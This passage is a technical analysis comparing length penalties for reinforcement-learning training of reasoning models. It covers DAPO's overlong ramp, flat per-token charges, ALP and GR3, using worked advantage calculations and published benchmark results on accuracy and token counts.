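Under the flat charge, a correct answer of 8,000 tokens scores about 0.20 points lower than one of 4,000 tokens, while under the ramp they score the same. A correct answer of 18,000 tokens scores only 0.05 points lower than one of 17,000 tokens under the flat charge, but 0.24 points lower under the ramp.

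These differences matter more than the deductions, because subtracting the group mean cancels any deduction that all rollouts share. The next table gives the advantages in two groups of eight rollouts. The first group has two right answers of 4,000 tokens, two right answers of 8,000 and four wrong answers of 8,000. The second has four right answers of 4,000 tokens and four of 8,000.

| Group | Rollout | Ramp | Flat charge |
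|---|---|---|---|
| Half right | Right, 4,000 tokens | +1.00 | +1.09 |
| Half right | Right, 8,000 tokens | +1.00 | +0.90 |
| Half right | Wrong, 8,000 tokens | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| All right | Right, 4,000 tokens | 0 | +1.00 |
| All right | Right, 8,000 tokens | 0 | −1.00 |

The flat charge favors shorter answers whenever lengths differ, however short the answers already are. The ramp discourages answers from getting too close to the length cap, but gives no direct incentive to shorten those that stay below its threshold.

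### What a flat charge buys

The best argument for a flat charge is that it matches the cost of running a model, since every generated token takes computing time. Training then aims to maximize the reward for accuracy minus a fixed charge per token. With rewards of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, one percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.02 points of reward, or 410 tokens at the charge given above. A developer willing to give up one percentage point of accuracy to save 1,000 tokens per answer would set the charge at 0.00002 per token. A flat charge also has no threshold to choose or to adjust as answers get longer.

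The ramp saves no tokens on easy prompts. *Just Enough Thinking* cites DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as using more than 10,000 tokens to add 2 and 3. An answer of that length would lose no reward under DAPO's settings.

By the same arithmetic, halving an answer from 8,000 to 4,000 tokens under a flat charge raises the reward as much as a gain of almost 10 percentage points in accuracy. On a hard problem, the flat charge also penalizes long attempts before the model has learned whether they work. Suppose the alternative is a guess after 2,000 tokens. Under the flat charge, a 12,000-token attempt has a higher expected reward than the guess only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 24 percentage points, whereas under the ramp any improvement is enough. At 18,000 tokens, the required improvement is 39 points under the flat charge and 20 under the ramp. The main argument for the ramp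 is that it gives the model this room to explore long attempts.

### Where accuracy peaks

A literature search found no experiment that trained the same model once with DAPO's ramp and once with a flat charge. In the closest study, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) used DAPO's training setup but replaced the ramp with other methods of length control at several strengths. They trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters with a cap of 16,000 tokens. One method was the Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP) from *Just Enough Thinking*, a per-token charge that is lower on prompts the model rarely solves.

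In many of these settings, accuracy rose with average answer length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best ALP run of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7 per cent with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the run without a penalty scored 19.5 per cent with more than 12,000. Picking the best of several ALP runs somewhat overstates the penalty's benefit, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B also did best at an intermediate length on all four maths tests.

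DAPO's ramp would probably not have brought answers down to the best length. If it started at the same fraction of the cap as in *DAPO*, it would penalize only answers longer than about 13,000 tokens, roughly twice the best length.

Other results favour training without a length penalty. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four maths tests, accuracy rose with length throughout the tested range, from 27.4 to 35.6 per cent for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3 to 21.5 per cent for Qwen3-4B-Base. On the other three, Qwen3-1.7B without a penalty matched or slightly beat its best ALP run.

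Nohara and colleagues also looked at why long answers can do worse. The decline remained when they doubled the evaluation limit to 64,000 tokens, so truncation was not the reason. As answers grew longer, the most frequent answer to a problem was right more often, but individual answers differed from it more often. A developer who samples many answers and takes a majority vote may therefore want longer reasoning than one who samples a single answer.

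*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports a similar peak for its own method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3). Instead of subtracting a penalty, GR3 multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

$$\hat{r}_i = r_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,|y_i| / \bar{\ell}}$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in the group and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the length penalty. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length, so making it shorter doesn't raise its score. The table shows accuracy and average tokens for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a cap of 16,384 tokens.

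| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0%, 16,531 | 23.6%, 15,799 | 83.9%, 5,399 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 39.6%, 13,054 | 31.4%, 12,985 | 85.6%, 7,138 |
| GR3, α = 0.10 | 43.2%, 10,759 | 31.7%, 10,701 | 88.2%, 3,419 |
| GR3, α = 0.20 | 45.1%, 10,174 | 32.4%, 10,250 | 88.9%, 2,838 |
| GR3, α = 0.33 | 45.2%, 8,381 | 32.8%, 8,137 | 89.3%, 2,214 |
| GR3, α = 0.50 | 40.5%, 7,923 | 29.6%, 7,399 | 87.1%, 1,705 |
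| GR3, α = 1.00 | 34.9%, 6,316 | 27.4%, 5,927 | 83.0%, 848 |

At α = 0.33, the model beat plain GRPO on AIME 2024 by 5.6 points with 36 per cent fewer tokens. Tripling α from 0.33 clearly hurt accuracy, lowering it by 10.3 points, but the results at 0.20 and 0.33 are too close to rank. Some pressure on ordinary lengths can therefore help, which is a point against the ramp, but only if α stays fairly low.

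### How strong can the penalty be before it discourages good answers?

GR3's developers chose α with a rule about advantages. An answer with the highest correctness reward and the average length of its group should not get a negative advantage:

$$\frac{r_{\max}}{1 + \alpha} \ge \mathrm{mean}(\hat{r}_1, \ldots, \hat{r}_G)$$

In a short calibration phase, they measure how often each candidate value meets this condition and choose the largest that almost always does, for example at least 99.9 per cent of the time. This gave a value of 0.33.

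The rule protects typical good answers, but not all of them. When every answer in a group is right, those longer than average get a negative advantage, however small α is. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* makes the same claim for groups where nearly all the answers are right, but there the length at which the penalty takes over depends on α. With 15 of 16 answers right and most lengths near the average, α = 0.33 discourages a right answer once it is about 1.3 times the average length, and α = 0.05 does so at about 2.4 times.

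When every answer in a group is right, an answer of average length can still score below the group's mean. If half of the answers are half the average length and the rest are one and a half times the average, the shorter ones score 0.86 and the longer ones 0.67. The mean score is 0.764, but an answer of average length would score 0.752. GR3 therefore filters out such groups.

With DAPO's rewards and 15 of 16 answers right, the flat charge discourages any right answer more than 2,560 tokens longer than the group's average. In the same group, the ramp doesn't discourage a right answer of up to 16,930 tokens if no other rollout reaches the buffer.

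### When accuracy collapses

A flat charge reduces accuracy if it is too high. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters using a reward of 1 for a right answer minus 0.005 per token. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the model's answers shrank from 78 to 29 tokens within 50 steps, and accuracy fell from 53.9 to 35.6 per cent.

Shortening its answers raised the model's reward even though its accuracy fell. On these figures, accuracy minus the charge rises from 0.15 to 0.21, because using 49 fewer tokens saves 0.245 points and the drop in accuracy loses only 0.183. The study presents the run as a reason to compress reasoning by other means, but it tested only one charge per token, which initially took 0.39 points from an average answer that could earn at most one.

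In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a collapse that the size of the per-token charge does not explain. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO in groups of 16 for 1,200 steps. Right answers earned 1 point plus a bonus of $0.3\,(1 - |y|/L_{\max})$, which falls by the same amount with every token. Two runs used this reward alone, and three more added a length term for wrong answers, with weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. The table shows accuracy and average tokens on MATH-500, where the model started at 88.8 per cent and 5,553 tokens.

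| Reward | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only, stable run | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| Right answers only, other run | 87.8%, 2,778 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| With wrong answers, 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
| With wrong answers, 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 62.8%, 832 | 61.8%, 991 |
| With wrong answers, 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

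Even in the stable run, answers were still getting shorter at the end, and accuracy had dropped by 3.4 points in the last 200 steps.

The collapsed run that gave a bonus only for right answers ended with less reward than it started with. At 59.6 per cent accuracy, the average reward on these problems cannot exceed 0.77, even with the full bonus. At the starting accuracy it was at least 0.89, leaving aside a separate reward for correct formatting. A likely cause of this overshoot is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of the per-token charge in groups where every answer is right.

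Lee and colleagues attribute collapse mainly to length penalties for wrong answers and report that every run with a continuous penalty of this kind collapsed. They count a flat charge of $0.3\,|y|/L_{\max}$ on all answers as such a penalty. The runs in the table are weak evidence for their explanation. One of the two runs without such a penalty also collapsed, and if every run had an even chance of collapsing, all three runs with one would collapse one time in eight. The paper's formula also gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, while the analysis assumes a lower one. At step 400, the run with the largest weight had the longest answers of the three, which fits the formula better than the analysis.

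A flat charge is attractive partly because it pushes for shorter answers on easy prompts, but those can also be the first prompts where accuracy falls. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* tested an earlier method that penalises right answers relative to the mean and spread of their lengths. After 800 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 was about the same as with plain GRPO. On the much easier MATH-500, it was 60.5 per cent, compared with 87.2 for plain GRPO, and a version one twentieth as strong reached only 76.0. In one example, the model rotated a complex number in a single line of reasoning and got it wrong.

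When right answers to an easy prompt all have similar lengths, that method penalizes a few extra tokens heavily. A flat charge keeps the penalty per token fixed, but GRPO's scaling has much the same effect when every answer in a group is right. The paper also reports that subtracting a length penalty lowered the task reward at every strength tested, and that a run with the length reward from *Kimi k1.5* collapsed.

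ALP also subtracts a charge from wrong answers, but it mostly trained without such trouble in the experiments by Nohara and colleagues. One run with a charge of 0.0001 per token failed, but it finished when they restarted it from scratch. They used dynamic sampling, which may have removed the groups most likely to cause a collapse.

Some methods reduce the length penalty when accuracy falls. Lee and colleagues propose a bonus for right answers that depends on their length relative to a running average for recent right answers, and that weakens when accuracy drops. It cut tokens on MATH-500 by 62 per cent while accuracy stayed close to the starting model's. Short-RL, covered in the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), applies the penalty only to right answers or turns it off if accuracy in the batch falls. These controls need settings of their own,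 which makes them less simple than a flat charge.

### A lower price on hard prompts

A uniform penalty is largest for problems that need long reasoning. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applied the same penalty to every reasoning step, and accuracy on AIME dropped severely. The paper suggests that this discouraged the deep reasoning that hard problems need.

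ALP addresses this by multiplying the price $\beta$ by the solve rate $s$:

$$r_i = R_i - \beta\,|y_i|\,\max\!\left(s,\ \tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $G$ is the number of rollouts. The lower limit of $1/G$ keeps a small penalty on prompts the model never solves. With a base penalty of 1/20,480 per token, an answer of 18,000 tokens would lose 0.88 on a prompt the model always solves and 0.22 on one it solves a quarter of the time.

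The ramp of Pardinas and colleagues uses the solve rate in the same way, but only for right answers. ALP gives wrong answers the discount too, so it more directly reduces the incentive to give up on hard prompts. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) applies its penalty only when a group's accuracy reaches a set threshold, instead of scaling the penalty gradually.

*Just Enough Thinking* reports the following results for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model already trained with reinforcement learning. Training with ALP took only 100 steps.

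| Test | Accuracy before → after | Tokens before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 81% → 80% | 2,326 → 646 |
| OlympiadBench | 47% → 51% | 3,309 → 2,107 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 22% → 24% | 3,906 → 2,254 |

The evaluation stopped every answer at 4,096 tokens. The original model's AIME answers averaged 3,906, so most of them probably never finished, and the comparison favours whichever model writes less. Under the same limit, ALP raised the AIME score of a second model in the study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, from 12 to 25 per cent. But in the GR3 experiments, which allowed up to 32,768 tokens, the same starting model averaged about 27 per cent over the two AIME years before any training. ALP seems to have kept most of that ability while using about a fifth of the tokens. Plain GRPO raised the average in the GR3 experiments to about 35 per cent, at around 13,000 tokens per answer.

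Taken literally, the $\beta$ of 0.0000001 in these runs deducts less than 0.002 from the score of a 16,384-token answer, which could hardly matter next to a reward of 1. Most of the pressure to shorten answers therefore probably came from groups whose answers were all correct or all wrong, where GRPO's scaling cancels both $\beta$ and the solve rate. If so, the adaptation to difficulty comes less from the formula than from the mixture of groups.

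After training, the model used 5.35 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, compared with 2.41 times before. The evaluation's length limit cut short the original model's longest answers, so the true change may be smaller.

ALP also changed how the model reasons. Answers shrank to 49 per cent of their earlier length and repeated phrases fell roughly in proportion, to 47 per cent of their earlier number, but words that signal checking fell to 34 per cent and words that signal backtracking to 38 per cent. The model that Pardinas and colleagues trained with their adaptive ramp instead came to devote a larger share of its steps to checks. The two results come from different models and different measures (keyword counts for ALP, GPT-5.4's division into steps for the ramp), but the contrast fits the worry that penalising every token removes useful checks along with padding.

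### A ramp that shortened ordinary answers

Accuracy can also fall under a graded penalty, so not every loss under a length penalty is evidence against the flat charge. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long documents. A judge model scored each answer by the share of listed criteria it met. In one run, they added a ramp, a penalty that began at 8,000 tokens and grew linearly until the reward reached 0 at 16,000. The table shows accuracy on CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks that require learning from a supplied document, and the median length of the reasoning.

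| Model | CL-bench | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.8% | 7,626 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 24.6% | 10,481 |
| Reinforcement learning with the ramp | 20.9% | 4,012 |

Reinforcement learning with the ramp left the model worse than it was before training. The 3.7-point gap between this run and the one without a penalty is more than twice the typical sampling error on 1,899 tasks, but each setup was run only once.

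The threshold was close to the model's ordinary answer length, so the penalty probably applied to a large share of rollouts from the start. Surprisingly, the median fell to half the threshold, although the ramp gives no reward for shortening an answer from 7,000 to 4,000 tokens. Penalizing the longest answers may have trained the model to write shorter answers in general. The training questions may also have needed more reasoning than the test questions, in which case the ramp applied more often than the test lengths suggest. A ramp can avoid shortening ordinary answers only if its threshold is well above their length, and perhaps not completely even then.

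### Using both

A developer can combine the two by adding a low charge on every token to a ramp near the cap:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = -\mu\,|y| \;-\; \lambda \cdot \min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{|y| - (L_{\max} - B)}{B}\right)\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the deduction per token, and $\lambda$ and $B$ are the ramp's factor and width. The two deductions together must take no more than 1 point. At full strength, they would take 2 points from a correct answer at the length cap, which would then score −1 under DAPO's rewards, about the same as a short wrong answer. If the flat part instead deducts 0.25 at the cap and the ramp 0.75, correct answers of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens differ in reward by 0.05, and those of 17,000 and 18,000 tokens by 0.20.

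Combining the ramp with a per-token charge makes most sense when the charge depends on the solve rate. ALP's charge almost disappears on prompts the model rarely solves, which are also the most likely to produce truncated rollouts, but the ramp would still discourage those rollouts. On easy prompts, answers would seldom come near the ramp's threshold, so nearly all the pressure to shorten them would come from the charge.

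Published methods that combine length penalties give them similar roles but use different formulas. *GTPO and GRPO-S* uses DAPO's ramp only on hard prompts, if at all. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* gives overlong rollouts −1 and also penalises correct answers that are longer than the average correct answer in their group, more strongly on easy questions.

DAPO's dynamic sampling drops groups in which every answer is correct, which is where a flat charge could save the most tokens. Anyone adding the charge to DAPO also has to decide whether to keep those groups. Keeping them brings back the full-strength advantages that may have caused the collapses, unless training scales advantages over the whole batch, as Mistral's does.
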